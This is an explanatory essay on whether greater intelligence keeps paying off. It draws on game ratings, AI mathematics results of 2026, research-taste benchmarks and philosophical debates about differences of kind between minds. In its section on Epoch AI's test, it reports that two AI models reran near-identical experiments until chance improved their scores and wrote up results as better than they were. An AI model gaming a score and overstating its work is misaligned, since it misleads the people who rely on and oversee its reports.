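Some activities, such as contests and research, have no fixed target that a skilled person could already be close to. A chess player who stops improving falls behind rivals who keep improving, and a scientist who solves one problem usually finds harder ones to work on. If greater ability keeps helping beyond the level of the best people, we should expect to see it there. Games provide the most exact evidence, because ratings put players of every strength on one scale.

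### What a rating gap means

An Elo rating predicts how many points a player will score against an opponent, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. If the opponent's rating is *D* points higher, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score | Stronger player's points for each point the weaker one scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 200 | 24% | 3.2 |
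| 400 | 9% | 10 |
| 800 | 1% | 100 |

Against a single opponent, returns shrink quickly as a player's lead grows. A player who starts level and gains 200 rating points scores 26 percentage points more, but going from 400 points ahead to 800 adds only 8, because nobody can score more than 100 percent. The same 400-point gain matters much more against a stronger opponent. If that opponent is rated 400 points above the first, the gain turns an even match into one the player wins ten to one.

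The formula sets no maximum rating, but in a game that leaves little room for skill, such as tic-tac-toe, nobody can be rated far above a competent adult.

### Engines beyond the champions

In chess, it proved possible to play much better than the best people. IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs (engines) kept improving for decades. Magnus Carlsen holds the highest rating any person has reached, 2,882, while the top engines are rated around 3,600. Engines mostly play each other, so their ratings are only loosely comparable with human ones. Taken at face value, the gap means that Carlsen at his best would score one or two points in a hundred games against a top engine.

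Strong engines also draw with each other increasingly often, which suggests they are nearing perfect play. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match between its program AlphaZero and a version of the engine Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It won 96 percent of the games that had a winner, but its total score was only 57 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. If an engine won 2 games out of 100 and drew the rest, it would lead by just 7 points. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines, almost every game in recent world championship finals was a draw.

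Organisers of engine tournaments get round this by starting games from lopsided positions, where one side is already in some trouble. The stronger engine then wins more often, because it can save bad positions that its rival loses. A difference in ability that hardly shows on an easy task can still show on a harder one.

Go has a bigger board, and its usual scoring rules make draws impossible. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1. The following year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing against itself, beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0. It also won 89 of 100 games against a later version that had been beating top professionals. About two years earlier, Go programs had still been losing to the best human players.

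These programs are specialists, so their success does not show that a more intelligent person would play much better. An Elo rating also reduces strength to a single number, which can hide weaknesses. In 2023, the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program using a trick that another program had discovered.

### How big a head start makes up for the gap

When one side wins nearly every game, we know it is better but not by how much. We can measure the gap with a handicap, the head start the weaker side needs for an even game.

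In chess, the stronger side can start with fewer pieces. In 2016 the engine Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top players, various small head starts, such as an extra pawn, and won the four-game match by one point. In 2020 it gave the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon an extra knight in each of six games and lost 5–1. Smerdon's rating was roughly 900 points below Komodo's, but he scored like a player rated 280 points above it, so the knight was worth about 1,200 rating points. Six games are too few for a precise figure, but the knight clearly outweighed the gap in skill.

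The result depends on whether the engine has been trained to play against people. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so when it starts a knight down, its search finds only slower and faster ways to lose. Leela's developers trained special versions of their engine to start with missing pieces against weaker opponents. These versions avoid exchanges and keep the game complicated, and they have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. Others start without a rook or even the queen and still win many fast games against good amateurs. People make more mistakes when they have less time, so an extra knight helps them much more in a slow game than in a fast one.

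In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Each amateur rank of difference should be worth one stone. About 30 ranks separate a beginner from a first-level expert (1 dan), and a professional might still give that expert many stones. In 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, two stones and won. Professionals used to guess that they would need three or four against a perfect player.

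Both sides of the debate over returns can find support in these stones. Measured in handicap stones, the gap between the best person and perfect play may be only a tenth of the gap between a beginner and a champion, which fits Chollet's picture of a ball that is already fairly round. But in an even game, a gap of those few stones is enough for the program to win nearly every time. Whether an AI could outplay people therefore depends partly on whether the starting position gives people an advantage comparable to the extra knight.

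### Small differences and large rewards

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a small difference in talent can bring a large difference in income. Customers don't consider two mediocre performances a substitute for one excellent one, and in some markets the best person can serve many more customers at almost no extra cost.

Suppose that listeners value an evening with one singer at $21 and with another at $20. If each sings to 500 people a night, the better singer can earn $10,500 and the other $10,000, a difference of 5 percent. Now suppose that both sell recordings instead, which cost almost nothing to copy, and that a million listeners value them at $21 and $20. To win customers from the better singer, the other has to keep cutting the price, eventually to almost nothing. The better singer can then charge just under $1 more and sell to everyone,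 earning nearly $1 million, while the other earns nearly nothing. (Real audiences disagree about who is better, so lesser singers do sell some recordings.)

Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier applied a similar idea to chief executives in 2008. In their model, replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented one would raise a company's value by only 0.016 percent. But the most talented one earns more than five times as much as the 250th, because even a tiny percentage of a very large company's value is a lot of money.

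High pay at the top is therefore poor evidence that the best people's work is much better. But a small improvement can still be worth a lot to society. In the recordings example, a million people each get music that they value $1 more, so the small difference in talent is worth $1 million. Research results are similar, because everyone can use a good method once somebody has found it. A method that makes AI models 1 percent cheaper to train saves $10,000 for a company that spends $1 million on training and $100 million for one that spends $10 billion. Everyone can also use the same AI model at once, so even a slightly better model may be worth a great deal.

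### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have worked on some open problems for a century or more, so an AI that solves one has clearly gone further than the best people had. This happened repeatedly in 2026. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the run began on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The Jacobian conjecture was also resolved later in the run, and on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives Quanta Magazine's figure of 377 and adds that most of them came from a single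 prompt.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, confirmed the next day that the proof is correct. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

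In this field at least, the best people were far from what is possible. But the Riemann proof is an imperfect measure of AI's own ability, because Alpöge guided the work for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The October results are better evidence of AI's own ability, since most needed so little human help.

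The proof also depended partly on the volume of writing. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person who read 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to get through them, so no mathematician, however gifted, could have written such a proof alone. It may be this long partly because it is still rough, and a much shorter proof may exist. In October, experts had already worked through an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and one of them called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

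Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because it needs no laboratory and its answers are easy to check. Williams says the skill needed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

### Choosing experiments

Most sciences progress through experiments, and a good researcher gets more out of each one. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in AI research. They wrote eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. In each task, a person or an AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

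The main measure is a multiplier that shows how much less computing a model needs than the expert to reach the same result. A model that matches in 20 hours what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

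The models' final scores show no such acceleration. Relative to the expert's, they have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two findings are compatible because extra computing usually brings smaller and smaller improvements. Suppose an expert's second 20 hours raise the score by only 3 percent. A model with a multiplier of 2 saves all of those 20 hours, but its advantage might be hard to notice in the results after 40 hours. Returns to better judgement can therefore look large or small, depending on whether we measure the time saved or the quality of the result.

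Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the work for originality and found that none of the 540 submissions from 18 models contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this doesn't by itself show a limit specific to the models. About 72 percent of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20 percent followed an existing recipe, and 8 percent changed a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent something new. The tasks were also unusually tidy. When the researchers hid the scoring method in four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

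Other tests of research judgement are less favourable to AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and another human researcher would agree about 77 percent of the time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. In *rTaste* (2026), most of the experiments that models proposed were sound, but few opened a new direction.

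The first two of these tests can't detect judgement that is better than people's. A model with better judgement than the researchers would disagree with them, or propose work that nobody had published yet, and would lose points for it. The two tests are therefore good evidence that models don't yet think like experts, but weaker evidence that their ideas are worse. TasteVal avoids this problem because it bases its scores on what happened in the experiments.

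### Inventing a method, and ordinary paid work

The research group Epoch AI tested invention directly by giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a new way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the human method. After adjusting for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

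Two newer models had probably read the human paper during training and still failed to match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. However, this was a single task with a high standard. Research teams try many ideas and publish the ones that work, and Epoch AI chose this method because it had succeeded. A typical expert with one attempt and 3,000 hours of chip time might also have fallen far short of it.

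*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader picture by testing AI agents on real freelance projects. The best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5 percent of them. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Progress has been very fast, but one of the strongest public models still falls short of a competent freelancer on most projects.

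Opus 5.5, which beat the best experts at choosing experiments, scored only about 21 percent on the same index of freelance work. This is another sign of how uneven AI's abilities are, and a forecast for freelance work based on choosing experiments would be far too high. The low score does not show that greater intelligence is of little use in freelance work, since people do these projects well and the models still do them worse.

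### Smarter, faster or more numerous

To see what greater ability adds, we can compare it with AI's two other advantages, number of copies and speed.

Suppose that a system has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem in one attempt. A hundred independent copies have a 63 percent chance that at least one will succeed, and 1,000 copies are almost certain to. If the chance is one in a million, 1,000 copies still have only a 0.1 percent chance. A smarter system that raised the chance from one in a million to one in a hundred would be worth 10,000 times as many copies. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* copies succeeds is

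1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The formula overstates how useful copies are. Copies of the same model tend to share its blind spots, so their attempts are not independent. Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. This is easy when a computer can check a proof, but hard when 1,000 copies each recommend a different business strategy.

Speed helps in a different way, because a fast thinker can learn from one result before trying the next. Anthropic sells a version of Fable 5.2 that gives the same answers but produces text up to 2.5 times as fast, for twice the price. However, a fast system gains little when it has to wait for a slow process, such as a crop growing.

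Within limits, more thinking can make up for less ability. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It wrote down predictions in advance and read more of the literature, and its results were then statistically indistinguishable from those of the newer Opus 5.5. It cost 42 percent more, though, and the margin of error was wide. If a modest gap in ability can be closed for only 42 percent more, the extra ability is useful but replaceable. We don't know what closing a large gap would cost, or whether any amount of thinking would be enough. Few people would expect a thousand average chess players voting on each move to beat Carlsen, for example.

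The chess and Go results are the best evidence that better judgement is an advantage by itself, because newer programs still outperform older ones when both have the same time to compute their moves. The mathematical results of 2026 reflect a mix of ability, speed and volume, and nobody has published a comparison that separates their effects.

### Ability that builds more ability

AI research differs from chess in that its product can do more AI research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky focuses on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". People or machines can invest computing power and better algorithms in AI to get more thinking, which they can use to find further improvements. The returns are how much further improvement each round brings. Yudkowsky considers evidence such as the growth of chess programs, and proposes that each side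 of the debate write down its return curve so that others can check it against history.

As a simple model, suppose that AI systems do all the research and need 12 months to double the amount they can do in a year. The next doubling will be harder because they have already found the easiest improvements, but they will have twice the capacity. If each doubling takes *r* times as much research as the one before, it takes *r*/2 times as long.

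| Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

Returns diminish in all three rows because each doubling takes more research than the last. Yet progress speeds up in the first row and slows drastically in the third. Without other limits, all the doublings in the first row would happen within 48 months. That is impossible in practice, so some other limit must stop the acceleration. People who agree that intelligence has diminishing returns can therefore still disagree about whether AI progress will explode.

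Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be "Easy"?*, an online forum post, argues that returns just beyond the human level will probably diminish quickly, and its author is baffled that many people expect otherwise. By contrast, when Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that their results from single chips and tasks with quick feedback also hold for a company's largest experiments.

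Even fast self-improvement might not give one project a decisive lead. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that the argument for a compounding lead works only if self-improvement is the fastest way for an AI to progress. If it could progress faster by buying or copying what others had developed, its rivals could do the same.

### What intelligence has to wait for

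Amodei lists five things that can limit the gains from greater intelligence, and the online simulator *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* lets users vary them by field. Experiments take time because cells divide and patients recover at their own pace. Some questions need data that nobody has collected yet. Some systems are too complex to predict, with chaotic systems the extreme case. People impose constraints, such as laws, safety rules and reluctance to change their habits. Physical laws set limits that no intelligence can get around, such as the speed of light.

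He expects only the last of these limits to be absolute. He thinks the others will loosen, though he does not know how fast or in what order. An intelligent system could, for example, run cheaper experiments or persuade a regulator to speed up a procedure. In 2024 he also thought that AI would probably help to build stronger AI, but with less effect than many people imagine, because each further gain in intelligence helps less than the one before.

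The first limit best shows how being smarter differs from being faster. Suppose a project takes ten months, five of thinking and programming and five of waiting for experiments. A system that thinks ten times as fast finishes in 5.5 months, and even infinite speed could not get it below five. A thousand copies could run many such projects side by side but would not finish this one any sooner if each experiment depends on the last. But a system that needs 2.3 times less experimentation, like Opus 5.5 in TasteVal, cuts the waiting from five months to about 2.2. Combined with the faster thinking, this shortens the project to 2.7 months.

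## Whether the differences at the top are differences of kind

Greater speed or more copies can make up for lower ability only if the weaker mind would eventually finish the task. A slow typist can finish the same letter as a fast one, but a dog could never write it. Some people think future AI systems, or even the most able people, differ from the rest of us roughly as we differ from dogs. Others think any gap in ability between two reasoning minds is due only to speed, memory and what each has learned.

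### Three tests

Three tests make the vague phrase "difference of kind" more exact. The time test is whether the weaker mind could do the task with as much time as it liked, including time to study and take notes. The explanation test is whether it could follow the answer once somebody explained it. The numbers test is whether enough minds like it, working together, could match the stronger one.

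The tests can give different results for the same task. Archimedes worked out the areas of some curved shapes in the third century BC, but nobody had a general method until Newton and Leibniz developed calculus about 1,900 years later. Many 17-year-olds now learn it in a year. The many people of similar ability who lived during those 1,900 years didn't discover calculus, but they could presumably have learned it from a good teacher.

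Here are some plausible verdicts on four harder cases:

| Weaker mind and task | More time | An explanation | More minds like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year-old, calculus | Probably not enough | Helps with simple parts | Almost certainly not enough |
| Average student, research mathematics | Unknown | Often conveys the claim, seldom the proof | Probably not enough |
| Dog, train timetable | Not enough | No help | Not enough |
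| Von Neumann's colleagues, his mathematics | Often enough | Enough | Often enough |

Whether a six-year-old could learn calculus given enough time depends on whether we let the child's brain mature. Many six-year-olds will learn calculus within 12 years, but by then they have the brains of 18-year-olds. A fair test of the effect of time alone would let the child's knowledge grow while the brain stayed at a six-year-old's stage of development, and nobody can run that experiment.

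Nobody has run the experiment on average students, though it is possible. It would mean paying a few hundred of them to study one branch of mathematics for 30 years. Students who give up after a term may have reached a limit, or they may have been bored or badly taught. Explanation also comes in degrees. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to another cube, and that the same is true for every higher power. Most students can grasp this statement in a few minutes, but even a trained mathematician needs a long time to follow the proof.

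A dog can learn the routine that a timetable describes. Hachikō went to Shibuya station in Tokyo to meet his owner's train, and kept going for more than nine years after the owner died. But no dog has learned that marks on a board stand for trains, including trains it has never seen, and a thousand dogs would not learn this either.

The mathematician John von Neumann is the usual example of a person who seemed different in kind. The physicist Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate, wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's indicated a species superior to man. Enrico Fermi reportedly told a colleague that von Neumann could calculate in his head ten times as fast as Fermi, who was ten times as fast as the colleague. George Pólya recalled that if he mentioned an unsolved problem in a lecture, von Neumann was likely to bring him the solution at the end.

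These stories are mostly about speed. Eugene Wigner, who had known von Neumann since school, thought Einstein's understanding was deeper and more original. Von Neumann's colleagues could read his proofs, use them and extend them, which suggests, by the explanation test, that the gap between him and them was one of degree. But the people who told these stories were among the most able in the world, so we can learn little from their accounts about the gap between von Neumann and an average adult.

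### Bostrom, Deutsch and McGinn

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways a system could far exceed people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds that together achieve far more than any one of them. A quality superintelligence, as Pablo and Leo summarise it in *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". People could match the first kind given enough time and the second given enough people, so only a quality superintelligence would differ from us in kind.

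Companies already have some collective intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, gives the example of the retail chain Target, which was probably much smarter than any individual at setting up procedures and incentives so that someone would be there to respond quickly. But working them out may have taken months or years.

Bostrom argues that minds can differ in quality as well as speed. Making an elephant's brain run faster would not give it language, and some otherwise able people cannot recognise a tune. He infers that there may be talents no human has, and that we wouldn't notice the lack. He sees no reason to think evolution gave us the full set. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, he calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" and says we filled that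 role because we got there first.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that getting there at all is what counts. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's argument has four premises:

1. Everything in the world has an explanation.
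2. Understanding an explanation is a form of computation.
3. Any general-purpose computer can perform every computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
4. The human mind is general-purpose in this sense, and people can add speed and memory with tools such as pencils and computers.

It follows that people can understand anything that any mind can understand. On this view, chimpanzees don't create explanations at all, so they aren't a counterexample. Deutsch thinks minds have a threshold similar to the one for computers, where the slowest general-purpose computer can run the same programs as the fastest if it has enough memory. His view therefore allows that humans only barely crossed the threshold.

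The philosopher Colin McGinn reaches the opposite conclusion about at least one problem. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it, as a monkey presumably cannot form the concept of an electron. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and asks how we could discover it. Introspection shows us our experiences but not the brain, and our senses show us the brain only as an object in space. When we theorise about the brain, we introduce only concepts that help to explain what we observe there, and we never need to mention consciousness to explain it. He concludes that we cannot find the property in any of these ways, though a different kind of mind might find it easily.

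McGinn's claim about theorising is the weakest step in his argument. Physicists have arrived at concepts, such as quantum states, that resemble nothing anyone can perceive. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also objected to the comparison with monkeys. A monkey is not puzzled by electrons, because it can't understand the question, whereas people do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. That is a real difference, but it doesn't guarantee that we can understand the answer.

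Neither side can easily test its claim. If humans cannot understand a concept, nobody can give it as an example. And if people fail to understand something for 1,000 years, Deutsch can say they need more time or better ideas.

### What writing and tools can make up for

Deutsch's third premise is a theorem about computers, but it doesn't cover how long a computation takes. Suppose a language model performs 100 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word. A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 3,200 years to produce the same word. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that Deutsch confuses what a mind could do in principle with how well it performs. Two computers can both be general-purpose without being equally capable.

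Even a person who lived long enough to finish the calculation might not understand the word they had produced. A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* argues that they could have learned in kindergarten to carry out every basic logical operation, but would not have known what the steps were for or been able to work them out again after forgetting them. Being able to carry out any computation is therefore different from being able to understand any explanation, and Deutsch needs a separate argument that people can understand any explanation.

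alanf, who defends Deutsch online, accepts that the two are different. But if people learn to write AI programs with general intelligence, he argues, speed and memory will not limit what we understand, so critics have to say what other limit there is. One weakness in this reply is that developers don't write today's AI models line by line. They train them, and often can't explain how the result works.

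A second answer to alanf is that people may be able to relate only a limited number of things at once in working memory, the small store that holds what we are thinking about at the moment. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked adults to interpret graphs in which the effect of one factor depended on several others. For example, people might prefer fresh cake to frozen, but only if it is chocolate and has no icing. Performance fell when the number of factors rose from three to four, and with five factors, participants did no better than chance. They could see the graphs the whole time, so writing the information down would not have been enough to overcome the limit.

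The usual reply is that people can treat a complicated thing as a single unit. A student first sees a derivative as a long procedure with limits and fractions, and later as one object that can be part of something else. Similarly, a statistician can calculate a five-factor interaction with a formula and use the answer correctly. The disagreement is over whether this counts as understanding the interaction. If it does, tools can greatly extend what people can understand, but if understanding means seeing how all the parts fit together, five factors may already be too many.

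Writing also helps people follow long arguments. Suppose someone misreads one step in 100. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error is about 1 in 23,000. If they reread every step and independently catch 99 percent of the errors, the chance rises to about 90 percent. Extra time can therefore make up for unreliability, but it can't help with a step whose point the reader never sees, however often they reread it.

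Deutsch's view is also hard to reconcile with how much people differ. The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him whether someone with very low ability could come up with the theory of quantum computing. The interviewer cited a survey that put more than a fifth of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, and said that such people can't total a bank deposit slip. According to the survey's own report, however, many people at that level could do such sums, and about a quarter were immigrants who might still have been learning English. According to *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, Deutsch attributes differences between people to what they have learned and not to their intelligence. That explanation can fit almost any result, because anyone who fails to learn a subject may have lacked the right ideas or the interest.

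For a person with 50 working years, a large enough difference in speed has much the same effect as a difference of kind. A system that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person does 50 years of thinking in less than two days. Even if Deutsch is entirely right about what people can eventually understand, a person would never catch up with that system.

### Crowds against one expert

A 1999 chess game was a rough version of the numbers test. Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They voted on each of their moves and had a day to decide. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

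The crowd was much stronger than a large group of average players. Four talented teenagers recommended moves, a school of Russian grandmasters published analysis, and some voters used chess programs. Irina Krush, who was 15, kept a shared record of every line people had examined, so they did not have to repeat each other's work. She also found the crowd's best-known move, a new idea on move ten, and voters followed her recommendation on every move from then until move 50. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an internet crowd that lacked this kind of organisation.

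In 2025, a crowd held the world's best player to a draw. More than 143,000 people signed up to play Magnus Carlsen in a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, which makes memorised openings useless. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* reports that they had five coaches, cast 508,000 votes over six weeks and forced a draw by repetition on move 32. They nearly lost on move five, when a move that would have given away a piece got 35 percent of the vote and came within 700 votes of being chosen. *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* reports that a similar crowd of about 70,000 had lost to the former world champion Viswanathan Anand the year before.

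The near-disaster shows why numbers alone don't help much. Suppose that 60 percent of players can find the right move in an easy position. A vote among 1,001 of them will almost always be right. But if only 10 percent find the right move in a harder position, while 40 percent make the same tempting mistake, adding voters makes that mistake more likely to win. In a position like that, a crowd does better than its typical member only if it has a way to find the few people who are right and persuade the others, as Krush did.

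These games therefore show that a well-organised crowd with strong players in it can compete with a champion, but not that average players could. A draw is also easier than a win, since a crowd may get one by avoiding serious mistakes, without outplaying its opponent.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best evidence for the explanation test comes from a study in which some of the world's strongest chess players tried to learn ideas from AlphaZero, the program that taught itself the game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that the program used and people did not.

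The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, because the stronger version had presumably learned something late in its training. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with worse lines from its search. They then looked in the program's internal activity for a pattern that was consistently stronger in the chosen line, and treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

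The researchers next checked whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, partly because it required an earlier version that had not already learned the concept. Finally, they compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games and dropped 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts because the grandmasters' games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's.

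Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
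|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, most strong players would capture a pawn to continue an attack on the king, but AlphaZero brought its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. In another, it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a long-term advantage. One grandmaster called one idea useful but "not natural".

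Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the numbers of concepts on which players improved and got worse imply a standard error of at least 0.3. A gain this large would still be fairly unlikely to arise by chance. The study also had no comparison group that saw solutions unrelated to the concepts, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

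If the gain is real, the best human players can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, even though they had not found it themselves. That fits a difference of degree. But the researchers had selected concepts that a weaker version of the program could learn, and the players who studied them were among the best alive. The study does not show whether AlphaZero also uses ideas that no person could learn, or whether an ordinary club player could learn any of the selected concepts.

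Professional Go players have studied AI programs for years, but they still seem better at imitating the programs' moves than at understanding them. According to *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, says that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind AI moves. One player describes learning from AI as developing a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move. But human experts also rely on intuitions they can't fully explain, so this alone is not a sign of a different kind of mind.

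Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined the inner workings of another grandmaster-level chess program. They could detect familiar human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early stages of its processing, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in later stages. The researchers describe these later stages as alien. A simpler explanation may be that a program close to choosing its move no longer needs to track who controls the centre.

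### Whether one scale is enough

Discussions of minds far more intelligent than ours usually assume that minds can be ranked by intelligence. Among people, this works fairly well because abilities tend to go together, but it may work less well at the top. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who first described general ability, noticed in the 1920s that scores on different tests correlate less among able people. Detterman and Daniel found in 1989 that the correlations were about twice as high in the groups with the lowest IQs as in those with the highest. Later studies disagree about the size of the effect, and some of it may come from test ceilings. If the effect is real, a single number describes the most able people less well than it describes others, which fits the uneven abilities of many precocious children. But uneven abilities don't show that the most able people have abilities that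 others lack entirely.

AI systems are much more uneven. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, they conclude that no single scale can rank all minds. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman performance on some tasks with mistakes that few people would make.

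Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image classifiers as an example. A change to a photograph that is too slight for people to see can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which people don't take as proof that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has the other abilities that usually go with a high IQ in people.

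Their argument has a limit, as an invented example shows. Scores are out of 100:

| | Proofs | Freelance projects | Tidying a kitchen | Equal weights | Proofs count for 80%, the others 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 80 | 60 | 63 | 54 |
| AI today | 95 | 40 | 5 | 47 | 81 |
| Later AI | 99 | 90 | 70 | 86 | 95 |

Whether the person or today's AI ranks higher depends on how much weight each ability gets. The later AI ranks above the person under any weighting because it is better at everything. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence therefore doesn't need a single scale, since it requires a system to far exceed people in virtually all domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as human minds are built differently from AI. This prediction about future systems doesn't follow from the fact that intelligence has many dimensions.

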